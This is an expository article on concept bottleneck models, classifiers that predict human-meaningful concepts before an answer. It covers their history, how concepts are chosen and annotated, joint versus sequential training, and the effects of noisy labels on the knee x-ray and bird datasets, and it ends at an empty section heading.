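# Building classifiers from human-meaningful concepts: describing data first, then learning how the descriptions relate to the answer

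## Classifying in two steps: from raw data to concepts to an answer

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning classifier that first describes its input in terms a person can check, such as "this x-ray shows a bone spur", and then computes its answer from that description alone. Most neural-network classifiers instead map the raw data straight to the answer, and the quantities they compute along the way have no names. The two-step design appeals to people who want to know why a classifier gave its answer, or who want to correct it when its description is wrong. Most of the research examines how much the design reduces accuracy and whether the named quantities measure the concepts they are named after.

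Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from an x-ray by looking for signs such as a narrowed gap between the bones, bone spurs at the edges of the joint, and hardened bone near the joint. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained two kinds of model on this task. One predicted the grade directly from the pixels, without producing any findings that a radiologist could check or change. The other first predicted ten numbers, one for each of ten findings that radiologists record, and then computed the grade from those numbers alone. A radiologist who doubts the second model's grade can read its value for joint space narrowing, change it, and see whether the grade changes.

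Some vocabulary will be needed throughout. The raw input, x, is the data as recorded: pixels, words or sensor readings. A concept is a property with a name and a meaning that people can check on an example, and the concept set is the list of all the concepts a given model may use. The concept detector, g, turns the raw input into concept values. The label predictor, f, turns concept values into the final answer. With d numbers in the input and k concepts, the whole model is

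ŷ = f(g(x)), where g: ℝᵈ → ℝᵏ and f: ℝᵏ → ℝ.

Each knee image x has 512 by 512 pixels, so d is about 262,000, while k is 10. The name "bottleneck" refers to this reduction from about 262,000 numbers to ten. Koh and colleagues used a standard image-recognition network for g and a small three-layer network for f. An end-to-end model instead learns to predict the answer directly from x, with no named concepts in between.

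Concept values can be hard (yes or no) or soft (a probability or a score). To train g, developers usually need concept annotations, which record the concepts present in each training example, but no one has to supply them once the model is in use. Concept accuracy is how often the concept values are right, and task accuracy is how often the final answer is right. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. An intervention means replacing a predicted concept value by hand and recomputing the answer. Koh and colleagues expect interventions to be meaningful only where concept accuracy is high. If the number labelled "bone spur" does not track bone spurs, a radiologist learns very little by editing it.

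It matters that the answer depends only on the concept values. Many networks predict the concepts and the answer side by side from shared internal layers, because training on the concepts can improve those layers. In such a network, editing the bone-spur value doesn't change the grade, because the grade isn't computed from it. A developer can make the grade depend on the concepts by giving f both the concepts and the raw input. But the raw input is then a side channel through which information about the same bone spur can also reach the answer, so editing the concept value no longer isolates the effect of that concept.

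The definition does not require the concepts to cause the answer. In Koh and colleagues' example, swelling may correlate with arthritis strongly enough to be a useful concept, even though causing swelling in a healthy knee would not cause arthritis. An intervention changes a number inside the model, so its effect shows how the model behaves rather than what would happen to the knee.

### Hand-written features and after-the-fact explanations

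Long before they had neural networks, people used feature engineering to build classifiers on meaningful intermediate quantities. An engineered feature is a quantity that a computer calculates from the raw input by a rule that a person wrote. For the knee, a programmer might write a routine that finds the edges of the two bones and measures the gap between them in pixels. Koh and colleagues point out that feature engineering resembles their own method in that a person decides in advance what the intermediate quantities will be. But in feature engineering a person also writes the function that calculates each quantity from the image, so the features tend to be low-level ones, like edges and distances. A concept bottleneck model learns that function from examples that a person has labelled, so it can use concepts that a radiologist recognises easily but that no one knows how to write a rule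 for.

The other related approach looks for concepts inside a network that has already been trained end to end. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple model that tries to predict a concept from a weighted combination of the network's internal activity. Concept activation vectors are closely related. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes them as directions in the network's internal space that correspond to a concept, which researchers use to measure how sensitive the answer is to that concept. Neither tool constrains the network's design or training.

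Probing can be applied to a network that already exists, but it relies on the network having learned the concept unprompted, which may not have happened. Koh and colleagues checked this by training linear probes on their end-to-end models. On the knee x-rays, the best probe had an average concept error (root mean square) of 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottleneck models. On a second task, naming bird species, the probes got 9 percent of the bird attributes wrong and the bottleneck models 3 percent. Even when a probe predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the network's internal activity to change only that concept. So one could find that the activity carries information about a narrow joint space without being able to test whether that information affects the grade.

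### From checkers to concept bottlenecks

Judging from a list of meaningful quantities goes back to the early days of machine learning. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a program for checkers (draughts) that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach by a weighted sum of terms, each measuring a property of the board. Samuel fixed the most important term, the advantage in pieces, by hand as part of defining the program's goal. The program selected 16 more terms from his list of 38 and learned their weights through play. It compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. A term that repeatedly came out as the least useful moved to the bottom of a reserve list, and the term at the top replaced it. After 28 games the program was approaching the level of a better-than-average player.

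Samuel wrote g himself and the program learned f. The program scored positions rather than sorting them into classes, but the structure is the same. Samuel acknowledged that much depended on g. He had tried several abstract ways of scoring a board "without regard to the usual checker concepts", without success. He would have liked the program to generate its own terms, but he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. He also couldn't program some of the concepts that expert players appeared to use, because he couldn't define them well enough. A few terms on his list had no connection to checkers lore. He had found them more or less by accident, and one measured how widely the pieces spread out around a diagonal of the board.

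Samuel later replaced the weighted sum with lookup tables, which he described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*. The program played much better but still could not beat masters. In his epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he criticized the whole arrangement and called the program's improvement "more a triumph of brute speed". The program had the board properties he had managed to write in and game records showing which moves strong players chose. It had no access to how those players reasoned or how much weight they gave each property, so it had to infer the weights by gradual adjustment.

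Fifty years after the checkers paper, computer vision researchers could handle concepts that nobody could program by learning detectors for them from labelled examples. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) did this in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They computed engineered features, such as edge strengths and colour values, from regions of the face, and used them to train 65 detectors for attributes that people can describe, including "smiling", "eyeglasses", "senior" and "round jaw". A final classifier then compared the two photographs' lists of 65 scores. Each detector needed at least 1,000 labelled faces. The team paid online workers to label the faces and kept only the labels on which three workers agreed. This gave them more than 125,000 labels in a month for under $5,000.

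The detectors' accuracy ranged from 64 percent for wavy hair to over 95 percent for smiling. Together they still cut the error rate on a standard face benchmark by 24 percent relative to the best earlier method. But Kumar and colleagues suspected that many cues to identity are hard to describe concisely, so they also built a second set of detectors that scored how closely part of a face, such as the nose, resembled that of a particular reference person. These needed no attribute labels and cut errors slightly more, by 26 percent. Using both sets cut errors by 32 percent, which suggests that the describable attributes had missed some useful information.

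In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used named attributes to recognise animal species for which they had no training photographs, which an ordinary classifier cannot do. They regarded this lack of photographs as normal, because the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object and image collections exist for very few of them. Their data, which ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009) makes available for download, consist of 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal and a table with 85 attribute values for each kind. The table is older than the image collection and originated in a 1991 paper in the journal *Cognitive Science*.

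The method first learns attribute detectors from the animals that have photographs. Suppose zebras are not among them. The detector for stripes can learn from tigers and the one for hooves from horses. When a photograph of a zebra arrives, the system runs its detectors and looks for the animal whose row in the table best fits the results. It can name the zebra without having trained on one because the second step needs no examples of the new class. A person describes the class instead, and that description serves as f.

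Systems of this kind soon lost ground to end-to-end networks, which learn their own features, after one such network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Koh and colleagues recall that these networks became more accurate than the early attribute models. Attributes remained in use mainly where training examples were scarce. People came to believe that they had to choose between accuracy and an intermediate step they could understand. Concept layers began to reappear around 2018 in systems for particular jobs, such as diagnosing retinal disease. The 2020 paper then described a general method, which resizes one layer of an ordinary end-to-end network to have exactly one unit per concept and adds a penalty during training whenever a unit's output differs from its concept annotation.

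Research on the two-step approach grew slowly at first, then quickly. The survey by Knab and colleagues includes two papers from 2020, two from 2021, six from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. More than 80 percent of the surveyed works deal only with images. The rest cover text, tables, video and time series. This limits the evidence, since a concept like colour has no counterpart in a series of sensor readings, and a finding about bird photographs may not apply to emails or heart traces.

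### The two datasets that recur

Work on images often uses the same two datasets, and both have quirks that affect how to read the results. The first is a collection of knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of patients who have the disease or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients. Each data point is one knee at one visit, and patients had up to five visits over four years. The answer to predict is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard measure of severity, which normally runs from 0 to 4. They merged the lowest two grades because the recorded findings did not distinguish most of those knees, which leaves a scale from 0 to 3.

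Radiologists had recorded 18 findings. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of them, including cysts and calcium deposits in the cartilage, because each was absent from at least 95 percent of the training x-rays. That left too few positive examples to learn from, and keeping these concepts made the grading worse. The remaining ten are scored on a scale rather than marked yes or no. Four describe bone spurs and four describe hardened bone, covering the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and the shin bone. The other two describe joint-space narrowing on the inner and outer sides.

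Some of the zeros in these annotations are guesses. Apart from joint space narrowing, the findings were assessed only in patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers assumed that everyone else had none of them. A single reader assessed most of the findings, while two readers assessed the grade and followed a procedure for settling larger disagreements. More importantly, radiologists use these same findings to decide the grade, which makes OAI a favorable test for a concept bottleneck. Success here is weaker evidence about tasks without written criteria.

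The second dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, about 59 per species, and the task is to name the species. Each photograph is labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. These labels were noisy because each came from a single crowdworker who was not a birding expert, and one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. Koh and colleagues reduced the noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows count as having black wings. They then kept only the attributes that belonged to at least ten species, which left 112.

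The vote removes a lot of noise, but it also makes the annotations describe the species rather than the individual photograph. In OAI, two knees with the same grade can have different findings, whereas in CUB every training photograph of a species has the same 112 values, even when the bird is a female or juvenile that looks different from the typical adult male, or when a branch hides the wing. A detector that identified the species and then reproduced its values would match these annotations perfectly, even if it detected nothing about the wing.

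## Choosing concepts: what makes a feature meaningful to a person

A concept can have a plain English name and still confuse the people who need to use it. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that helps social workers decide whether to investigate a report of possible child abuse. It is a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, and it uses more than 400 features to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. People had picked the features by hand and described them in ordinary language. Yet when the researchers showed social workers how much each feature contributed to a score, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation. One feature was described as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as those about food aid, seemed to the social workers to be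 unrelated to abuse.

Researchers often use the phrase "interpretable feature" without saying what it means. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that used it or a close equivalent, and only 30 offered even a brief definition. Seven of those 30 counted a feature as interpretable if people had chosen it or would choose something similar. The 400 child-welfare features would meet that definition. The team therefore split the idea into ten properties, based on five projects in which they had built models for working professionals. They intended the properties for tabular data and thought images and text needed their own discussion, but most of the properties apply just as well to the concepts in a bottleneck model.

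| Property | What it requires | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | The reader knows every word and code in the name | log(humidity) | x12 |
| Human-worded | The name uses the reader's natural phrasing | gender: male | gender is male: TRUE |
| Understandable | It refers to a real-world quantity the reader can reason about | age | log(humidity) |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it bears on the answer | horsepower, for a car's top speed | parents' missing birth dates, for risk of abuse |
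| Abstract concept | It combines measurements into an idea the reader already uses | participation in an online course | hours of video watched |
| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the raw data | average heart rate, next to the full recording | an estimated value that looks like a real reading |
| Simulatable | The reader could recompute it from the raw data | total miles driven per year | "yearly miles", which might be a total, an average or a trend |
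| Predictive | It correlates with the answer | horsepower, for top speed | colour, for top speed |
| Model-compatible | The model accepts its format | "colour is blue", yes or no | colour as a word, in a linear regression |
| Model-ready | It has the exact form the model trains on | horsepower rescaled to a standard range | horsepower in ordinary units |

Log(humidity) appears twice because a reader may know both words without knowing whether a value of 1.7 means a dry day. Every human-worded feature is also readable, every simulatable one is trackable, and every model-ready one is model-compatible. A feature can be predictive without making sense to a person. In the child-welfare model, missing birth dates for both parents lowered the risk score considerably, and one expert could not imagine why that would protect a child. A feature can also look relevant to everyone and have no predictive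 power.

### The model's version and the reader's version

Many of these properties conflict because the form that suits the model is often bad for the reader. Zytek and colleagues illustrate this with a public dataset in which each row describes a 30-by-30-metre patch of Roosevelt National Forest in Colorado. One patch has an elevation of 3,179 metres. A developer might standardize that number (express it as a distance from the average) and feed the model 0.784. The developer might also replace the name of the wilderness area with four yes-or-no columns, one per area, because many models can't take a word as input. Both steps help the model but make the data harder for a forester to read.

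Converting features for the reader partly means undoing these steps, by converting the number back to metres and merging the four columns into one named area. It can also mean adding steps the model doesn't need. For example, an elevation of 3,179 metres becomes "subalpine", an ecological zone, whereas an automatic split into equal ranges would give "2,525 to 3,192 metres". Horizontal and vertical distances to water of 450 and 56 metres become a single distance of 453 metres, and three measures of illumination at different times of day become one "light level".

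After these conversions, an explanation no longer describes exactly what the model computed, and Zytek and colleagues warn that someone could exploit the gap. If a model that predicts reoffending raises the scores of Black defendants, its developer could hide the effect by including race in a broad "socioeconomic factors" concept. A concept bottleneck model avoids part of this problem because its label predictor uses the same concept values that the reader sees. But a developer can still hide a factor in a broad concept when choosing the concepts. Requiring features to be meaningful to people may also prevent a model from finding unexpected patterns.

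How much conversion is worthwhile depends on the reader. Developers mostly want to improve the model's performance, so they need predictive, model-ready features and don't mind names that are hard to read. The social workers trusted their own procedure and wanted the model to point out things they had missed, so they needed meaningful, understandable and human-worded features. Clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery were used to seeing a patient's complete record. They wanted features they could recompute from the original signals, and often found the pulse trace more useful than an average pulse. Security analysts preferred the raw network logs to features derived from them, because they had to investigate the specific web domains a suspicious machine had contacted.

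People affected by a decision usually have no machine-learning expertise and often don't know the field either, so they probably need plain wording most. But the evidence for this group is weaker, because Zytek and colleagues worked mostly with decision makers.

### Granularity, values and definitions

Someone who has settled on a concept still has to decide how finely to divide it. The forest data list many soil types, each belonging to one of eight geological zones, and either the type or the zone could serve as a concept. Zytek and colleagues suggest choosing whichever is more useful to the reader. For social workers overwhelmed by detail, they propose combining referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one count. Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray model instead scores bone spurs separately at four places on the joint. Finer concepts let a reader check and correct more specific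 claims, but they also give the reader more to check.

Using fine and coarse concepts together creates the possibility of contradiction. If a model detects a school in a picture, it should also detect a building. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures this with the formula

consistency = 1 − (active fine concepts whose parent is inactive) / (all active fine concepts).

If "school" is active in 100 pictures and "building" is also active in 80 of them, consistency is 0.8. A model could score a perfect 1 by marking every concept as present, so models should be compared only if they activate similar numbers of concepts. When very few concepts could be active, a method that represents the hierarchy of specific and general concepts geometrically was more than twice as consistent as a standard one.

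A developer also has to choose whether to give each concept a hard value, a soft value or a probability distribution. Knab and colleagues found that most concept bottleneck models use soft values, typically between 0 and 1. These suit concepts that come in degrees, but a middling value is ambiguous. A score of 0.5 for "red belly" might mean that the belly is partly red or that the detector is uncertain. Hard values are easier to use in explicit rules but may be too rigid for subtle properties. A distribution takes more computation but can show degree and uncertainty separately. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, for example, putting nearly all the probability on 1 indicates a confident rating of 1, while spreading it evenly over the four grades indicates uncertainty.

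A written definition should be specific enough for two annotators to apply it alike. In a study described by Zytek and colleagues, Yadav and colleagues gave 35 online workers a feature's definition and formula and asked them to calculate its value on new data. Visual concepts rarely have formulas, but a similar check is to give two people the same definition and the same unfamiliar images and count how often they disagree. Wording matters a lot. When Cheng and Bernstein (2015), in *Flock*, asked online workers to turn observations about lying into questions, one wrote "Do the eyes shift round causing suspicion of lying?" To answer that, an annotator has to judge whether the person seems to be lying, which is the final answer, as well as what the eyes are doing. Another wrote "Is this person shifting their eyes a lot?", which is better, but each annotator still has to decide how much is a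 lot.

Annotators also need a way to record that they couldn't see something. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that each yes-or-no label in the original CUB bird data came with a certainty score from 1 ("not observable") to 4 ("definitely"). The usual processed version loses these scores because it keeps only a single list of attributes per species.

Zeros cause similar trouble inside the model. Knab and colleagues note that a concept value near zero can mean weak evidence that the concept is present, positive evidence that it is absent, or no information at all. If "outdoors" is at zero, a reader can't tell whether the model has ruled out an outdoor scene or has no evidence either way. The model therefore can't properly explain the label "living room" by the presence of a couch and the absence of an outdoor scene. It is also unclear what someone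 means by setting a value to zero during an intervention. The survey describes the problem as largely unexplored.

A partial remedy is to keep missing labels separate from negative ones. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses 1 for present, 0 for absent and −1 for not annotated, because labelling every image for every concept would have cost too much. Without the third value, a detector would learn that all the unlabelled images lack the concept. The scheme has no value for images in which the annotator could not see the relevant part, so a developer who wants to mark those needs a fourth value or a separate record of visibility. Similarly, charts that drew estimated readings exactly like real ones confused satellite operators in one of Zytek and colleagues' projects, and the operators asked for the estimates to be marked.

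### Choosing a concept and tying it to data

A developer who chooses "dog" as a concept must still establish which patterns of pixels count as a dog. Knab and colleagues call the choice of concepts and their meanings *semantics*, and the link between a concept and patterns in the data *grounding*. Often semantics comes first. Experts, or more recently AI models, supply a list of concepts, and the developer then builds detectors for them. Developers can also start from the data, using an algorithm to find recurring patterns that a person or a model then names. This is useful when nobody knows in advance which concepts matter, though some of the patterns may have no good name.

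*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a concept's grounding can vary while its name stays the same. The researchers took a network that classifies scenes and looked for the internal directions corresponding to 32 concepts, once with each of two image collections. Both sets of directions detected the concepts well in their own collection, but the two directions for the same concept had an average similarity below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The researchers suspect that differences between the collections caused this. For example, dogs appeared in 12 percent of the images in one collection and 0.5 percent in the other.

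Some concepts that people find obvious are hard for a network to detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues scored detectors by how well they ranked images with a concept above images without it, adjusting for how common each concept was. "Bathroom" scored 43.3, "toilet" 39.9 and "bathtub" 11.1. A network is unlikely to have recognized a bathroom by its bathtub if it finds bathtubs harder to recognize than bathrooms. On CUB, the median score was 2.3 for the bird attributes and 65.9 for the species.

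The CUB gap probably exaggerates how hard the attributes are to learn, because the species scores came from a network trained on birds, while the attribute detectors were simple linear models using features from a general-purpose network. On the scene data, however, switching to features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the answer, though they admit this is hard when so few datasets have concept labels.

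### Asking a crowd for concepts

Non-experts can also supply a concept set. Cheng and Bernstein built Flock, a system that collects concepts from paid online workers. Asking workers for concepts directly worked badly. When asked what makes a joke popular, they gave answers like "it makes me laugh". Psychologists had found that people notice deeper features when they compare examples, so Flock shows each worker one example from each class, such as a painting by Monet and one by Sisley. The worker guesses which is which and explains how they differ. Early versions revealed the right answer, but workers thought harder when they had to guess.

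Flock collects 300 explanations for about $20 and sorts them into 50 clusters by their wording. Workers write three versions of a yes-or-no question that summarizes each cluster. Other workers vote for the best version and answer it for five examples, which are later used to check the annotators. This costs about $15 more. The user can then edit or delete questions. Three workers answer each remaining question for every example, and Flock uses the majority answer. People therefore act as the concept detector, and a learning algorithm fits only the label predictor.

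Cheng and Bernstein tested the system on six tasks, each with two equally common answers, so random guessing is right half the time. For each task, they used ten randomly chosen questions from the crowd. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Computed features" are standard ones such as word pairs, except on the Wikipedia and question-site tasks, where the researchers programmed their own.

| Task | Workers guess the answer | Computed features | Workers' concepts | Both |
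|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet or Sisley | 64 | 69 | 74 | 77 |
| Honest or fake hotel review | 65 | 87 | 72 | 92 |
| Good or mediocre Wikipedia article | 78 | 77 | 78 | 84 |
| Popular or unpopular joke | 58 | 56 | 63 | 65 |
| Answer that the asker chose as best | 60 | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Truth or lie on video | 53 | – | 61 | – |

A model that combined the workers' concepts beat the workers' own guesses on five tasks and tied on Wikipedia. Most of the tasks had only 200 examples, so each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, and the smaller gaps could be chance. On fake reviews, word pairs did much better than the workers' concepts. The best results came from using both, but the word pairs give the label predictor a side channel, so a reader can no longer trace the answer to the named concepts alone.

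The workers were much better at naming concepts than at judging their importance. Ten workers ranked the concepts for each task, and their rankings had almost no relation to how strongly each concept correlated with the answer (the rank correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement). For jokes, the workers ranked repetition last on average, but it correlated most strongly with the answer. This is a good reason to let people propose the concepts and have an algorithm learn the weights.

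Paying three people to describe every new input gets expensive, so Cheng and Bernstein also tried to automate the detectors. They took 1,000 Wikipedia articles, used 200 of them to train a simple text classifier for each of the ten concepts, and predicted the concepts for the rest. A model using the predicted concepts reached 74 percent accuracy, compared with 78 percent using human answers on the smaller set. Some of the classifiers failed. The one for whether an article cited reputable references did no better than chance.

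### How many concepts a reader can use

Adding concepts gives the label predictor more information and lets the model explain more, but readers have limited patience. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied this tradeoff with 125 online workers. Some saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see in each photograph. The interface used the ticks to score four possible scenes, and the participant guessed which one the model had chosen. Others saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

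With 8 concepts, participants found 71.7 percent of those present and spent a median of 17.4 seconds on each image. With 16 they found 61.0 percent in 27.5 seconds, and with 32 they found 56.8 percent in 46.2 seconds. The researchers had selected images for which ticking every concept correctly would lead to the model's answer. The participants' ticks led to it 64.8, 63.2 and 63.6 percent of the time, respectively. The group with example images guessed correctly 60.0 percent of the time and took 11.6 seconds.

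The researchers then asked which explanation people would prefer, given that longer ones matched the model more often. 28 percent of participants chose 8 concepts, 33 percent chose 16, 21 percent chose 32 and 6 percent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is an upper bound. That seems too strong a claim about people's ability, since recognition fell steadily with no sudden drop at 32, and the researchers didn't test it beyond that. The results are better evidence of how many concepts lay readers will tolerate, and the researchers expect that a developer looking for errors might accept more.

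*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still uses this number as a benchmark and adds that accuracy was highest with 8 concepts. But accuracy with 8 concepts was 1.2 points higher than with 32, and individual participants' scores varied by more than 20 points.

Other evidence also favours short explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarizes a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants, in which longer explanations with more distinct ideas slowed people down and left them less satisfied. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) cites the limits of working memory as a reason to keep explanations short. It also compares several methods that extract concepts from trained networks. For some, adding concepts barely improved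 the match with the network's behaviour or made it worse.

These limits apply to how many concepts a person has to read at once, which can be far fewer than the model has available. A bird classifier can have 112 attributes and use only a handful for any one species. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) builds this into the design by arranging the concepts in a tree. At each branching point, the model uses a small group of concepts to choose the next branch, so its answer depends mainly on the groups along one path.

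## Training concept detectors from annotated examples

After choosing a concept set and collecting annotations, a developer still has to train both steps of the model. Each training example consists of an input x, its concept annotations c and the right answer y. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the recorded value, and training adjusts the network to make the total loss small. A concept bottleneck model needs two loss functions. L_C compares a predicted concept value with its annotation, and L_Y compares the final answer with the right one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training with these losses.

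In independent training, the developer trains the two steps separately. With i running over the training examples and j over the concepts, the concept detector g minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

and the label predictor f minimises

Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ).

Here f learns from the annotations alone and receives g's predictions only once the model is in use. Sequential training produces g in the same way, but then fits f to the concept values that g predicts:

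Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

Joint training fits f and g at the same time by minimising

Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)],

where λ is a positive number that sets how much errors in the concepts count compared with errors in the answer.

Suppose a detector often misses small bone spurs but measures the joint space well. Under independent training, f learns from a radiologist's annotations, so it gives bone spurs more weight than the detector's unreliable readings justify. Under sequential training, f learns from the detector's outputs, so it can adjust for the mistakes by relying more on the joint space. Joint training can also change the detector. If the "bone spur" value predicts the grade better when it also rises for some other sign of arthritis, training may push it that way. The grade prediction improves, but the value no longer measures only bone spurs.

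As λ approaches zero, the concept loss disappears and joint training becomes ordinary end-to-end training. The network still passes ten numbers to f, but nothing ties them to the ten findings. As λ grows very large, the annotations alone determine g, and f adapts to whatever g produces, which amounts to sequential training. On the knee x-rays, λ = 0.01 was too small. When Koh and colleagues replaced that model's predicted findings with the radiologists' own, its grades got slightly worse, because f had learned from numbers that didn't match the findings well.

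They chose λ = 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds, in both cases looking for the best task accuracy on held-out data that kept concept accuracy high. The two values are less different than they look because the formula sums the loss over all concepts, so a λ of 0.01 over 112 bird attributes gives the concepts a combined weight of 1.12.

Most later work trains jointly or sequentially. Fewer than one in ten of the methods that Knab and colleagues list use only independent training.

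### Training on concepts or finding them later

Those who argue for training on concepts still usually cite Koh and colleagues' 2020 study, which compared models trained this way with linear probes on end-to-end networks. The table gives the average concept error for each training method. The researchers had rescaled each knee finding by its standard deviation, so an error of 0.53 is about half a standard deviation.

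| Source of the concept values | Knee findings (root mean square error) | Bird attributes (percent wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.529 | 3.4 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.527 | 3.4 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.543 | 3.1 |
| Linear probe on an end-to-end network | 0.680 | 9.3 |

The training method made little difference to concept accuracy. On the knees, predictions from probes of the end-to-end network had an average correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' findings, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck models. To predict the grade, an end-to-end network doesn't need to keep a finding separate from others that point to the same grade, or to keep it at all if the grade doesn't depend on it. Koh and colleagues also probed a network designed to learn simple, varied internal quantities without any concept annotations. The error in predicting the knee findings was 0.676, so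 designing the network to be interpretable in general did not make it learn the radiologists' concepts.

Probing also requires annotated examples, so a developer who already has them and is free to train a new network has good reason to use them from the start. However, the comparison covers only linear probes on networks trained for one narrow task. Large general-purpose image networks may retain more information about the concepts.

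### When the annotations describe the species

The 3 percent error on birds overstates how well the detectors work, because most attributes are absent from most species. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 20 percent of the CUB concept labels are positive, so a detector that always answered "absent" would be right about 80 percent of the time. Koh and colleagues gave the rarer positive labels more weight in training to discourage this. They also reported F1 scores, which a model can't raise by always answering "absent". The bottleneck models still did better than the probes on this measure, scoring 0.92 against 0.77.

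The majority vote within each species creates a harder problem, because it can label a bird as having a striped chest even when the photograph shows only its back. Training then penalizes a detector that correctly finds no stripes in that picture, which pushes it to infer the stripes from something else, such as the head or the shape of the tail. Koh and colleagues did not use the dataset's visibility records in training.

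This also weakens concept accuracy as a test. A model could recognise the species directly, get it right 80 percent of the time, and copy out that species' attributes. When wrong, it would usually pick a similar bird, which might share 85 percent of the attributes. Its concept accuracy would be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 85 = 97 percent, the same as the published figure, even though it never checked the attributes individually. The real detectors may not work this way, but their score doesn't rule this out.

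The vote also ties the concepts to the answer. In a later CUB experiment in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025), a model given the correct value of every concept predicted the species correctly 99.8 percent of the time. The annotations alone are almost enough to identify the species. The knee annotations are a better test of whether a detector has learned a concept, because they vary within a grade.

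### What wrong annotations do

Park and colleagues measured the effect of annotation errors by flipping a random share of the concept labels before training. Their main experiments used independent training. With 40 percent of the CUB labels flipped, concept accuracy fell from 96.5 to 85.4 percent, while task accuracy fell from 74.3 to 4.0 percent. Flipping only 10 percent of the labels lowered task accuracy by 16.6 points. Errors in the species labels did much less damage, which Park and colleagues attribute partly to the linear label predictor's limited capacity to memorise wrong answers.

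A concept accuracy of 85.4 percent is only 5.4 points higher than the 80 percent a detector would get by always answering "absent". Flipping labels at random also hurts rare concepts most. If a concept is present in 20 percent of the photographs and 40 percent of its labels are flipped, 44 percent of the photographs end up with a positive label, and nearly three quarters of those labels are false.

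The noise did the most damage to the concepts that most influenced the answer. Park and colleagues identified the concepts that lost more accuracy than average, about 23 percent of the total. At 40 percent noise, the detectors were right about these concepts only 39.6 percent of the time, compared with 98.6 percent for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts all belonged to the group with above-average losses. The noise also harmed the label predictor. Even with every concept value corrected by hand, the model trained on the noisiest labels named only 53.1 percent of the birds correctly.

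Joint training can protect task accuracy from noise by letting the concept values stop matching their names, so a developer who checks only task accuracy could miss the problem. On AwA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, 40 percent noise lowered a jointly trained model's task accuracy from 88.8 to 81.7 percent, while an independently trained model's fell from 86.5 to 41.9 percent. But the joint model's concept accuracy dropped to 57.4 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for the independent model. On CUB, the joint model's concept accuracy dropped to 57.3 percent, far below the score for always answering "absent".

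Park and colleagues tried to limit the damage from noisy labels with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for network settings where small changes barely increase the loss. At 20 percent noise, it raised task accuracy on CUB from 50.4 to 54.2 percent. It helped slightly more with clean labels, raising accuracy from 74.3 to 79.0 percent, so it seems to improve training in general more than it counters noise. Correcting a few uncertain predictions helped much more. At 20 percent noise, correcting the ten least certain concept values for each bird raised the ordinary model's accuracy to 82.0 percent, compared with 62.1 percent for ten values chosen at random.

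Another option is to change the concept loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, penalises a detector heavily for confidently disagreeing with a label, even when the label is wrong. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces it with a loss adapted from methods that train a model to prefer one output over another. When labels were flipped at random, models trained with the new loss generally kept more of their concept and task accuracy than those trained with cross-entropy. Even with 40 percent of labels flipped, simple bottleneck models using the new loss could outperform more complex ones trained with cross-entropy.

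All these experiments rely mainly on artificial errors. Real annotators are more likely to confuse red with rufous than to mistake a striped chest for a plain one, and they tend to repeat the same mistake. Given enough examples, a detector can average out random errors, but it will learn consistent ones, so the 40 percent figures are best read as a stress test.

### Training with few annotations

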